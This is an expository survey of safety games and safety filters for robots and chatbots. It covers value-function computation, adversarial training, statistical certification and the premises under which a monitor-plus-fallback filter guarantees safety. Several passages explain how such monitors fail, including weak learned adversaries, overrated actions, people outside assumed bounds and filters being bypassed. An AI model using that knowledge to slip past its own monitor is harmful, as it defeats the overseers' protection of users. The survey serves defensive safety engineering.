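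The method also works when the beliefs come from a neural network. The team used an existing model that forecasts 64 possible futures for the movements of road users at a time, which gave a state with 200 dimensions. In one scenario at an intersection, the oncoming car suddenly turned left. The Deception Game policy had slowed down in anticipation and passed safely, while a planner that only replanned with each new forecast crashed. This is a single scenario, and the team designed its target and failure set by hand.

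### People respond to what the AI plans to do

A driver might make room for another car because they see that it is about to merge. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* uses such reactions to narrow the set of human behaviours the robot must guard against. Its system, SLIDE, controls a simulated robot arm that shares a table with a human arm. The table holds two mugs and two bottles. The robot and the human each want one object, and neither knows which one the other wants. The simulated human prefers a different kind of object from the robot's and will switch if the robot seems to be after the same kind.

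SLIDE uses a predictive model that takes the robot's planned movement as input, so D(z) depends on the plan as well as on the past. The robot's beliefs are part of the state, as in the Deception Game. Including the plan made the predictions more precise, reducing the average width of the bound from about 12.5 to about 8 on a scale where 20 covers every possible movement of a joint. When the human was changing their mind, the width fell much less, from about 13.7 to 12.8.

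Over 1,000 trials, SLIDE reached an object in 1.9 seconds on average and collided in 1.9% of trials. The same method with predictions that ignored the robot's plan took 2.5 seconds and collided in 1.5%, and a method that guarded against every possible movement took 2.6 seconds and collided in 1.4%. SLIDE's narrower bound saved about a quarter of the time but may have slightly increased collisions.

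This kind of bound could fail if people don't react as predicted, because the robot may choose a plan on the basis that the model predicts the person will give way. The study tested this with two kinds of human that were missing from the training data. A stubborn human who never changed their mind made little difference, with collisions in 1.8% of trials. A contrary human who always reached for the object that seemed to be the robot's target doubled the rate to 3.8%. All the training data and the humans in these tests were simulated, so the figures don't show how often real people give way to a robot arm.

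### Operational design domains for general AI systems

Roads and weather can define the operational design domain of a self-driving car, but a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious equivalent, because people use it for almost anything. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this makes its safety intractable to evaluate. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes that AI developers likewise assess the risks of each intended use separately. The description of a use would cover the field of application, the people involved and their roles, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the characteristics that put some groups at greater risk, and the assets that need protection.

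Proposals from 2026 turn such descriptions into conditions on safety claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) defines the domain as a certified subset of the possible states of the world, which can reflect rules as well as physical limits. For instance, a robot may be able to drive through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may forbid it at certain hours. If the robot leaves the domain, the system switches to a fallback that brings the robot to a safe state or hands control to a human.

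These conditions mostly specify who uses a system, where and for what. A safety game must also specify what those people might do. The condition "authorised employees" doesn't specify whether an employee will follow a warning, misread it or paste a password into the chat. A usable domain for a cooking assistant would need a clause about behaviour, for example that users may misunderstand any instruction but will not deliberately ignore a warning they have repeated back correctly. A designer could translate that clause into D(z), and critics could dispute it.

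A fallback for leaving the domain also works only if the AI can still prevent harm at that point. In the microwave game, a child who has ignored the instruction is already using a metal bowl, so the AI detects the departure too late. If the designer wants protection after a departure, the AI has to stay in states from which the fallback would be safe even against the excluded behaviour. By the monotonicity result, it then has fewer safe states.

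Stating a domain doesn't keep people inside it either. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models set up for one purpose would refuse requests outside it. All the models were unreliable at this, including the strongest. Adding reminders to the prompts improved the results considerably.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from collected data, because experts struggle to write one for complex systems. Data can reveal combinations of conditions that nobody would think to list, and the domain can be updated as more data arrive. But records of human behaviour contain only what people have already done. If a certain mistake never appears in 1,000 independent conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% with 95% confidence, or 3,000 cases in a million conversations. If the domain leaves out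 this mistake, the safety guarantee won't cover those cases.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to help construct the allowable set. A designer would describe the operating conditions in a prompt and have the model generate many different replies a person might give, including hostile ones. This would take few resources and could produce behaviour missing from existing records.

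Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared users simulated by 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when something went wrong.

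Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared users simulated by language models with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

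Neither study set out to construct an allowable set. A safety game needs simulated users to cover the whole range of human behaviour, but they don't have to behave in each way as often as real people do. The differences these studies found are therefore worrying, because simulated users who are too alike and too cooperative produce a set that is too small, which makes V too high. The AI would then treat some dangerous conversations as safe. A set drawn from a language model could also leave out the atypical users whom the worst-case approach is meant to include.

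Instructing the model to be difficult would widen the range, though only in ways that the designer or the model thinks of. It is safer to use simulated users only to add behaviour to D(z). If a simulated user finds a plausible way to come to harm, the designer can include it, which at worst makes the AI more cautious than necessary. Finding no harm among 1,000 simulated users would not justify excluding any behaviour, because real people may do something that none of them tried.

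## Computing the value function, exactly and approximately

Three things determine V at every state: the safety margin, the allowable human actions, and the model of how the information state changes. Calculating V exactly is practical only for games with a moderate number of states, or for physical systems described by three or four numbers. For anything larger, engineers have to approximate V, and an approximation can make a dangerous state look safe.

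### Working backwards through a finite game

In the microwave game, two passes of the Isaacs equation were enough. Each pass evaluates every AI action against every human reply at every state. With a million states and ten actions a side, that is 100 million combinations. A large game may also need many passes, because each pass carries the effect of a failure back only one step.

If only the sign of V matters, a quicker method deals with each combination once. It marks the failure states as lost, then crosses out each AI action if some allowable human reply to it leads to a lost state. A state whose actions are all crossed out is lost too, and the process continues until nothing changes. In the version of the microwave game where the child may ignore the instruction, metal in the microwave (X) is lost, so both kinds of advice (U and C) are lost as well. This crosses out two of the chatbot's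 three options at S, but the chatbot can still send the child to an adult, so S is safe.

The designer can compute V by repeating the same method with higher failure thresholds. If every margin below 2 counts as a failure, the states that remain are those with V of at least 2. A computer can work through 100 million combinations in seconds, so finite games are easy to solve as long as the list of states fits in memory.

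### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation on a grid

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a car has no finite list of states. Let V(z, τ) be the lowest margin that occurs within the next τ seconds when both sides play optimally. With no time to go, it is just the current margin, so V(z, 0) = ℓ(z). As τ grows, it changes according to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

∂V/∂τ = min{ 0, H(z) }, where H(z) = max over a, min over d, of ∇V · g(z, a, d).

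As before, g is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the list of slopes called p in Isaacs's condition. H is therefore the rate at which V changes when both sides choose their best actions. The minimum with 0 keeps V from rising as τ grows, because looking further ahead can reveal a lower margin but can't remove one already found. Once V stops changing as τ grows, it is the value for all future time.

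In the example of the car approaching the stationary queue, the value was V = p − v²/(2ū), with gap p, speed v and maximum braking ū. At 30 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 30 metres each second. Braking at b metres per second squared shortens the stopping distance at a rate of (30/6) × b = 5b metres per second, so V changes at a rate of −30 + 5b. At full braking, b = 6, the rate is 0 and the car keeps its 5 metres to spare. At half braking, V falls at a rate of 15 metres per second.

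A computer stores V at the points of a grid and estimates the slopes from neighbouring points. It then calculates H, moves τ forward by a small step, keeps the lower of the old and new values at each point, and repeats. The difficulty is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need 10⁶ values (4 megabytes) and six need 10¹² (4 terabytes). The walking robot that Wang and colleagues used has a 36-dimensional state, which would need 10⁷² values. They put the practical limit of grid methods at five or six state variables.

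Computing one solution used to take minutes or hours, so engineers did it in advance. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver fast enough to run while a robot is moving. On one workstation graphics card, it solves the three-dimensional pursuit game between two vehicles in 8.9 milliseconds with 51 points per dimension, and in 102 milliseconds with 101. A four-dimensional pursuit game takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per dimension and 220 milliseconds with 51. At the same precision, the solver is 5.9 to 17.5 times as fast as a standard program on the same card.

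At this speed, a robot could solve the game again whenever its assumptions about a person change. Tian and colleagues' robot car had to look up solutions computed in advance for each set of limits. Weekly and Bayen have not yet compared a safeguard that recomputes its solution with one that uses a stored solution.

Faster hardware doesn't remove the exponential growth; as Weekly and Bayen put it, "we only move the constants". At their speed per grid point, a six-dimensional game with 101 points per dimension would take about 29 hours and need about 200 times their card's memory.

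Grid solutions also contain numerical errors. On the four-dimensional game, the new solver's estimate of the size of the unsafe region initially differed from the standard solver's by more than 7%. The two solvers treated the edges of the grid differently and smoothed the solution by different amounts. When Weekly and Bayen matched these choices, the difference fell below 1%. Implementation choices can therefore determine whether a state near the boundary of the safe set is classified as safe.

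### Planning from the current state only

A robot that can work out a good plan from its current state doesn't need the value of every state. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Christie and Losey have the robot plan a whole sequence of actions against the worst human response within set bounds.

It starts by solving an easier game. Near a given plan, the motion is roughly linear and the cost roughly quadratic:

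next state ≈ Ax + Bu + Dw

cost per step ≈ xᵀQx + uᵀRu − wᵀSw

Here x is the state, u is the robot's action and w is the human's action. A, B, D, Q, R and S are matrices fitted to the real system. Mathematicians have long known how to solve such linear-quadratic games with a small set of matrix equations. The solution gives the robot a first plan and a first guess at the worst human response.

The robot then improves both sequences by random search in the real game. An inner loop makes small random changes to the human's sequence and keeps those that raise the robot's cost. An outer loop changes the robot's own sequence and keeps changes that lower the cost. Each loop also accepts some changes that make the result worse for the player making them, with probability e^(−βΔ), where Δ is the size of the loss. If β is 10, a loop accepts a loss of 0.1 about 37% of the time and a loss of 1 about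 once in 22,000 tries. Accepting some losses helps the search escape from plans that are better than similar plans but not the best overall.

The designer chooses a number λ, and the search considers only sequences of human actions whose squared distance from the robot's prediction is at most λ. If λ is 1, the imagined human could depart from the prediction by 1 unit at a single step, or by 0.2 units at each of 25 steps. Unlike a fixed set D(z), this limit applies to the whole plan, so a large departure early on leaves less room for departures later. But the robot replans at every step, which resets the allowance, so a real person could use all of it repeatedly.

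Christie and Losey ran 100 simulations in each of three settings. When the motion was linear and the cost quadratic, the random search had nothing to improve, and all the methods had similar costs. In a driving task, where neither condition held, their method had lower costs than two methods that used only linear-quadratic approximations. Solving that task exactly took more than an hour. They also tested two robot arms sharing a workspace, with one playing the human. The state had 26 dimensions, so they couldn't compute an exact solution, but their method again beat the approximations and needed less computing time. In a further test with up to ten simulated people, raising λ reduced collisions and made the robot's route longer.

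Twenty-four people then each built a Lego tower from parts scattered around a room while a small drone circled the same space. Each person spent five minutes with the new method and five with a linear-quadratic one. Coming within half a metre of the person counted as a collision. The new method caused significantly fewer collisions (p < 0.001), and participants rated it as safer and more attentive. The drone also completed slightly more circuits, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The participants were busy with their task and were not trying to get in the drone's way, so the study measures performance under ordinary behaviour, not the worst allowable behaviour.

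The method also has two limits as a way of establishing safety. First, its cost is summed over time, so progress towards the goal can offset a brief dangerous moment, which cannot happen with V. Second, the inner loop stops after a fixed number of tries, and if it hasn't found the worst human response by then, the plan looks safer than it is. The search also has to recalculate the whole interaction after every change, which Christie and Losey note is too slow when simulating the motion takes a lot of computation.

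### Learning, and why it needs a discount

Reinforcement learning can estimate V for many states without a grid. A neural network stores the estimate while the system plays the game repeatedly. After each step, the training procedure moves the network's value for z slightly towards the right-hand side of the Isaacs equation, calculated with the state z′ that followed. The updates are concentrated on states that come up in play, so an extra dimension doesn't automatically multiply the computation by 100.

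The ordinary Isaacs equation suits this procedure badly. It has many solutions, and an estimate that starts too low can stay too low. In technical terms, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the equation does not define a *contraction*, an operation that always brings two different estimates closer together. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem by adding a discount. With an adversary, the discounted safety equation is

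V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a, min over d, of V(z′) },

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. One can read γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. The closer it is to 1, the closer the equation is to the original.

This equation has only one solution. Suppose two functions solve it, and c is the largest gap between them at any state. Taking maxima and minima can't widen the gap, and the equation multiplies it by γ, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most γc. Each right-hand side equals its function, so c ≤ γc. Since γ is less than 1, c must be 0.

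At state C of the microwave game, a starting value of −100 never changed under the original equation. With γ = 0.9, it rises to −89.8 after one pass, is above zero after 38 passes, and converges to the correct value of 2.

The 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the contraction guarantees that step-by-step learning converges to the right solution. That guarantee applies most directly to a table with a separate entry for each state. A neural network changes its estimates for many states at once, so it may still fail to converge. Even so, Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions, far more than grid methods can handle.

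### The bias that discounting introduces

The price of a unique solution is that distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin is 2 at every step until an unavoidable failure with margin −1, after which nothing changes. At the failure, the discounted value is −1. One step earlier it is 2(1 − γ) + γ(−1) = 2 − 3γ, and n steps earlier it is

2 − 3γⁿ.

The true value is −1 all along, but the discounted value is negative only if γⁿ is above 2/3. For a failure ten steps away, γ has to exceed about 0.96. Raising γ extends the warning but slows the learning down:

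| γ | Longest warning before the failure | Passes for state C to rise from −100 to above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 steps | 38 |
| 0.99 | 40 steps | 392 |
| 0.999 | 405 steps | 3,930 |

The bias always makes states look safer than they are. Putting the true V into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ)ℓ + γV, which is at least V because V is never larger than ℓ. Further passes never lower the result, so the discounted solution is never below the true value. Training programs therefore often start with a low γ and increase it gradually.

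A designer can also lengthen the warning by making the failure margin more negative. With a margin of −10 and γ = 0.9, the warning comes 17 steps ahead instead of 3, but the designer then has to choose how negative to make the margin.

El-Hajj and colleagues propose a different discount that never changes the sign. In discrete time and with an adversary added, it would multiply the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ, which gives the equation

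V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), γ × max over a, min over d, of V(z′) }.

A failure with margin −1 in n steps now has the value −γⁿ, which is negative however far away the failure is. This equation also has only one solution. However, a margin that stays at 2 forever has the value 0, because 2γᵗ shrinks towards 0, and a failure 100 steps away has a value of about −0.00003 if γ is 0.9. The exact solution distinguishes these two cases, but a neural network with an error of 0.01 can't reliably do so.

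Learning can also go wrong because it looks ahead only one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* tested the discounted method on a simulated humanoid robot with a fixed walking policy and no adversary. Across three tasks, the learned values misclassed as safe 49% to 60% of the states that led to failure. The study's own method, which usually takes the worst margin over many recorded steps before relying on the network's estimate, misclassed 0.2% to 6.5% of them. With its lookahead cut to a single step, it did about as badly as the discounted method, so the short lookahead seems to be the main problem.

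The advantage was smaller when values learned in simulation were used on a real robot. The many-step method wrongly classed 20% of the dangerous states as safe when people pushed the robot and 31% when they threw balls at it, compared with 45% and 72% for the discounted method. Real sensors are noisier than simulated ones, and this noise makes a value less accurate if it depends on predictable movement far into the future.

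### Training an AI and an adversary against each other

To learn the value of a game, the training procedure needs an opponent. ISAACS, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, trains one alongside the robot's controller. It uses three neural networks: a *controller* that chooses the robot's actions, an adversary that chooses the disturbances, and a *critic* that estimates the safety value of each pair of actions. Training repeats four steps:

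1. The controller and the adversary play, and the program records the states, actions and margins.
2. The critic moves its estimates towards the right-hand side of the discounted safety equation.
3. The controller changes in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
4. The adversary changes in the direction that lowers it.

Two players who learn at the same time may never settle. Suppose the controller has a single adjustable number θ, the adversary has a single number φ, and the score is

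θ² + 2θφ + φ²/2.

The adversary's best reply to any θ is φ = −2θ, which makes the score −θ², so the controller should choose θ = 0. But if the adversary is slow to reply, the score's θ² term rewards the controller for moving away from 0. When both learn at the same small rate, they spiral away from 0. When the adversary learns more than twice as fast as the controller, both settle at 0.

MAGICS, a method Wang and colleagues developed in 2024, uses this effect by giving the adversary a faster learning rate. When it updates the critic's estimates, it also accounts for how both players would respond to the change, whereas an ordinary update treats them as fixed. Accounting for these responses requires second-order information about the networks, which multiplies the computation for a training step by about 10.5 in one version, or by 1.8 with an approximation.

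Wang and colleagues prove that MAGICS converges if training starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium. No one can tell in advance whether a new network starts close enough. The equilibrium is also only local, so neither player can improve by making a small change, but a very different adversary might still beat the controller. Convergence alone therefore doesn't establish that the learned value is correct.

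The team tested the approach on a simulated pendulum. The controller had to swing it upright and keep it there while the adversary pushed against it. They compared MAGICS with a simpler method that used the same learning rate for every network, and played each controller against both adversaries. These are the controllers' win rates:

| Controller | Against the MAGICS adversary | Against the simpler method's adversary |
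|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 66.5% | 80.75% |
| Simpler method | 61.25% | 80.25% |

If each controller had faced only the adversary it trained with, the simpler method would have looked better, with a win rate of 80% versus 66.5%. The difference came almost entirely from the simpler method's weaker adversary. When its controller faced the stronger adversary, the win rate fell by 19 percentage points.

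Wang and colleagues also compared MAGICS with ISAACS on a real four-legged robot while a person tugged it from different directions. Both systems had trained in simulation against forces of up to 50 newtons. With MAGICS, the robot stayed up for the whole 25-second test under forces that peaked above 120 newtons, while with ISAACS it fell under a lower peak force. This is encouraging for MAGICS, but a person can't pull exactly the same way twice, and surviving a few tugs doesn't rule out a fall at another angle.

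### Learning from the equation itself

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation directly, without playing the game. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, describe how it works. With τ as the time to go, the learned value has the form

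V(z, τ) = ℓ(z) + τ × N(z, τ),

where N is the output of the network. At τ = 0 this equals the margin exactly, so the network doesn't have to learn the starting condition. Training picks states at random, measures how far the learned function is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the discrepancy. It begins with short times and gradually extends them.

Small discrepancies in the equation can add up to a larger error in the value. If the equation is off by 0.01 per second everywhere, V can be off by 0.1 after ten seconds. Training reduces the average discrepancy over random states, and a low average can hide large errors in a few places. Dallas and colleagues point out that random sampling rarely finds the states that matter most, where the system can only just avoid failure.

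Their remedy is to calculate such states and add them to the training data. For the car and the queue, one could start with a car that has stopped exactly at the last bumper and run full braking backwards in time. This gives the shortest gap in which the car could still stop from each earlier speed. Dallas and colleagues use a general version of this calculation for a racing car near the limit of its grip. It made training faster and the learned safe set more accurate, and the resulting safeguard needs about 3 milliseconds per decision. Their calculation has no adversary, so it would have to be extended to handle another driver.

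Derajić designs the network so that its learned safe set can't include a position inside a detected obstacle, whatever errors the network makes. Since V can't exceed ℓ, the network learns only the amount to subtract from ℓ, and its design keeps that amount from being negative. The network can still underestimate the braking distance. Derajić also generates training examples by searching over sequences of extreme controls, such as full braking or full steering, instead of using a grid. This works for systems with up to 13 state variables.

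### Which way the errors go

Estimates of V from learned players can be too high or too low. A weak adversary raises the estimate by failing to find behaviour that would cause harm, and a weak AI policy lowers it by failing to find actions that would prevent harm.

The microwave game makes this concrete. Take the version where the child may ignore the specific instruction and an adult is at home. The true value at S is 1, and the right choice is to send the child to the adult. Now suppose that the adversary may not have learned to ignore the instruction, and the chatbot may not have learned to refer children to adults:

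| | Adversary has learned to ignore the instruction | Adversary has not learned this |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can refer the child | 1 | 2 |
| Chatbot only gives the instruction | −1 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, the chatbot gives the instruction in both cases and the estimate is 2. The designer sees a comfortable margin, but a real child who ignores the instruction will come to harm. In the lower left-hand cell, the estimate is −1, so the designer wrongly concludes that the situation is hopeless. That mistake may make the chatbot useless, but it doesn't hide a danger.

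In general, for any learned AI policy and any learned adversary,

worst result of the learned policy against all allowable behaviour ≤ V ≤ best result of any AI policy against the learned adversary.

Only the left-hand side can establish safety, and it requires a search over everything the human may do. The score of the two learned players against each other may be above or below V, or even equal V by accident if both players are weak.

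It therefore makes sense to put more effort into the adversary than into the policy. One useful test is to freeze the finished policy and train several new adversaries against it from different starting points. Any failure they cause reveals a real weakness in the policy, but if they cause none, a stronger adversary might still succeed. To rule that out, the designer has to overestimate what the human can do, as Inala and colleagues did when they calculated a region containing every position the other car could reach.

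### Checking a learned value by sampling

Engineers can also check a learned value function statistically. They draw states at random, run the learned policy against the learned adversary from each one, and compare the lowest margin in each run with the value the network predicted.

*Scenario optimisation* uses these runs to set a cautious threshold. Of the sampled states that led to failure, the engineer takes the one with the highest learned value, and from then on treats a state as safe only if its value is higher than that. A bad threshold would be one where more than a fraction ε of all states lie above it and still lead to failure. With N independent samples, the probability of ending up with a bad threshold is at most

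(1 − ε)ᴺ.

For ε = 0.1% and a one-in-a-million chance of a bad threshold, the engineer needs 13,809 samples. This number doesn't depend on the dimension of the state, which makes the method attractive when the state has too many dimensions for a grid.

*Conformal prediction* measures how far the network overestimates the margin. Suppose the engineer samples 999 states, subtracts the lowest margin that occurred from each state's learned value, and sorts the differences from smallest to largest. Let q be the 990th difference. With a probability of at least 99%, the lowest margin for a new state drawn in the same way will be at least its learned value minus q. If q is 0.4, the system should treat a state as safe only when its learned value is 0.4 or more.

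Both figures are rates among all sampled states, which can be misleading. Suppose 5% of all states look safe, and 1% of all states look safe but lead to failure. Then one in five of the states that look safe is dangerous. An engineer who wants a low error rate among the apparently safe states has to sample from those states specifically.

The certificate is also valid only for this learned adversary and this way of choosing states, so it doesn't cover human behaviour that the adversary didn't try. If the adversary never ignores an instruction, none of the 13,809 runs will show what happens when a child ignores one.

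A worst-case opponent would look for the states that the AI misjudges, rather than choosing states at random. Suppose that one in 1,000 apparently safe states is dangerous, and that a person has ten actions available at each step. In three steps they can steer the interaction to any of 1,000 states. If the errors are scattered at random and the AI doesn't react, the chance that at least one of those states is dangerous is 63%. After four steps, with 10,000 states within reach, it is more than 99.9%. In practice the AI would react, but it has to recognise the danger first, and these are the states that it misjudges.

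The AI's own choices add to the problem, because it looks for the action with the highest learned value and so tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose that 100 actions are all unsafe and the network wrongly approves each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it approves at least one is again 63%, and the AI will then choose an approved one, even though a check on randomly chosen actions would have found an error rate of only 1%.

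### Why people are harder than cars

Realistic models of people make all these difficulties worse, starting with the size of the state. Hu and colleagues handled uncertainty about a person's type by adding the car's beliefs to the state. With two possible types, this adds one number, which makes a grid with 100 points per dimension 100 times larger. Ten types would add nine numbers and make the grid 10¹⁸ times larger.

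What a person does next may also depend on something they remember from much earlier. A chatbot that guards against misunderstandings may have to track which warnings a person has read, which they have confirmed, and what they have said about their situation. Forty such yes-or-no facts have about 1.1 trillion combinations, roughly as many as the points of the six-dimensional grid. A neural network can compress these facts into a shorter summary, but the summary may omit some that matter for safety.

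Language also makes the set of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Random search works for a robot partly because a small change in movement usually has a small effect, whereas a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "do not use a metal bowl". A learned adversary can suggest harmful replies, but nobody can check that it has found the worst one.

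The hardest problem is probably the lack of a simulator that anyone has good reason to trust. Grid methods, random search and self-play all require a way to predict what follows from each pair of actions. For a car, engineers can make these predictions from the laws of motion and check them on a test track. For a person, the predictions have to come from a model learned from data, and the adversary will exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a harmless remark will cause panic, the adversary will use that remark and V will be too low. V can also be too high, because the adversary may never discover a harmful reaction that is missing from the data.

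More data from real interactions would help, but the most informative data would come from interactions that go badly. Wang and colleagues were able to have someone pull at a robot until it fell over because only the robot was at risk, whereas a similar test of a chatbot would put the person at risk.

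## Using the value function at run time

An AI that always followed the optimal policy of the safety game would be useless, because that policy only tries to keep the margin high. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can avoid every stationary obstacle by never moving. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. A chatbot could be similarly unhelpful by referring every question about food to an adult.

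Bajcsy and Fisac propose a *safety filter* that lets the AI follow its ordinary policy for helping people until safety is at stake. The filter checks each action before the AI takes it and replaces any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed.

### Fallback, monitor and intervention rule

The filter has three parts. The *fallback policy* pursues only safety. For each action the ordinary policy proposes, the *monitor* checks whether the fallback could still keep the person safe afterwards. The *intervention rule* allows the action if it passes this check and otherwise substitutes one that does, such as the fallback's own action.

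A designer who knows V exactly can use it as the monitor. Write

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(z), min over d in D(z) of V(z′) }

for the lowest margin the AI can guarantee if it takes action a now and plays its best from then on. The action passes if Q(z, a) is at least 0.

The car is approaching a stationary queue at 30 metres per second, with 110 metres to go and one decision per second. If it holds its speed, after one second it will be 80 metres away and need 75 to stop, so Q is 5 and the filter allows the action. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it will be 79 metres away and need about 85, so Q is about −6 and the filter blocks the action. The car holds its speed. A second later, at 80 metres, holding it again would fail the check, so the filter brakes fully and the car stops with 5 metres to spare.

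Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter of this kind blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. The ordinary policy can then perform as well as any safe policy, and its designers can ignore safety. They can also retrain or replace it without repeating the safety analysis. Since nobody can compute V exactly for most systems, practical filters use a cruder fallback or an approximate monitor.

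### Why a filtered AI stays safe

Let K be the set of information states from which the fallback keeps z out of the failure set forever, whatever allowable actions the human takes. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor approves the fallback's action in the starting state z₀, the filtered interaction never enters the failure set, for any ordinary policy and any human behaviour within D(z).

The proof is by induction. Assume that the monitor passes an action at z only if z is not a failure and every allowable human response, with every possible observation, leads to a state in K.

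At the start, the monitor approves the fallback's action at z₀. So z₀ is not a failure, and every state that can follow is in K, where the fallback stays safe. Hence z₀ is also in K.

For the inductive step, suppose zₜ is in K. If the proposed action passes the monitor, then zₜ₊₁ is in K, because the monitor is accurate. Otherwise, the filter uses the fallback. The fallback is safe forever from zₜ, and therefore from whatever state comes next, so zₜ₊₁ is again in K.

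Every state of the interaction is therefore in K, which contains no failure states. If the intervention rule substitutes an action other than the fallback's, that action must also pass the monitor, so the first case applies.

The filter always has a safe action available because it can always use the fallback. As Hsu and colleagues point out, it may never use the fallback and only preserve the option of doing so. The proof doesn't depend on the ordinary policy's goal, so it covers even a policy trained to cause harm. An overly strict monitor doesn't break the guarantee either, because a false alarm only makes the filter use the fallback unnecessarily.

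The fallback doesn't have to be optimal either, but a poor one makes K smaller. If the car's fallback brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 metres instead of 75 to stop from 30 metres per second, so the filter has to step in much earlier.

Hsu and colleagues apply the theorem to a robot exploring a building without a map, with braking as the fallback. The monitor allows a movement only if the robot could then stop within the space its sensors have already found to be empty, so the robot doesn't need to predict what is around the next corner. Nothing in the building moves, so new observations can only add to the known empty space, and a safe stopping path stays safe.

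### When a premise fails

The proof needs a correct world model, an accurate monitor, a human who stays within D(z), a safe starting state, and failures that show up in z. If any of these is missing, the filter still runs and may prevent harm, but the theorem no longer applies.

If the world model is wrong, an action can pass the monitor and lead outside K. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* guards against this during training by letting an adversary perturb the model's predictions. It also cuts off imagined sequences of events once they leave the region that the training data support. The fallback then has to cope with model errors, but only those the designer allows the adversary to produce.

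The proof fails if the monitor passes an action that it should have blocked. One such mistake is enough, because the next state may have no safe action left. Such mistakes are more likely with a learned monitor, because the AI tends to pick actions that the monitor overrates.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) shows what can happen when the other party leaves the assumed bounds. In a hardware test, a four-legged robot walked between waypoints while avoiding a small drone. The model used in training had the drone keep a constant heading and speed, but in the test it turned towards the robot at random. The Hamilton-Jacobi guarantee did not cover a turn into the robot's path, and when the drone made one, a filter based on the Hamilton-Jacobi solution let the robot collide with it. The study's own filter avoided the collision.

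The theorem's guarantee applies only if the starting state is safe. The starting state can be unsafe when someone switches the filter on halfway through an interaction, for instance after a chatbot has given a child vague advice and can no longer add a warning. Robot designers can often choose a simple start, such as standing still on flat ground, but chatbot designers have less control because a user may already be in danger when they send their first message.

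The last premise is easy to overlook because the theorem guarantees only that z stays out of the inferred failure set F. If a chatbot's reply distresses a user who doesn't mention it, the filter's guarantee can hold even though the user is harmed.

Bajcsy and Fisac add the condition that, in deployment, unauthorised people must not be able to remove or alter the filter. The theorem doesn't cover actions that bypass it.

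### Reading a value or playing out the game

A monitor can read the safety value of a proposed action from a trained network. This takes a single calculation, but the value is only as accurate as the network. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate what would happen if the AI took the action and then switched to the fallback.

Such a simulation must assume something about what the other side will do. *ISAACS* certifies its learned fallback by calculating a region that contains every possible outcome. This method is robust but cautious, because the region also includes outcomes that couldn't happen. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method overrode the robot five times as often as a least-restrictive filter. Sampling random disturbances is less cautious, but it needs a reliable estimate of how likely each disturbance is.

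Nguyen and colleagues instead simulate one match between the learned fallback and the learned adversary. A simulation can't run forever, so the robot has to reach a state in which it can remain safe, such as a stable stance, within H steps. The score of the match is

max over τ ≤ H of min{ m(z_τ), min over s ≤ τ of ℓ(z_s) },

where m is at least 0 when the robot is in a stable stance. The score is at least 0 exactly when the robot reaches such a stance without failing on the way. If it is negative, the filter blocks the proposed action and uses the fallback.

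One match would be enough to test an action against the worst possible opponent, but the learned adversary may be weaker. The fallback could therefore win the match and still fail against a stronger opponent. If the simulator is accurate, a loss does prove that the fallback can fail after that action. To make the adversary harder to beat, training keeps a leaderboard of the most effective policies found so far, according to Nguyen and colleagues' project page.

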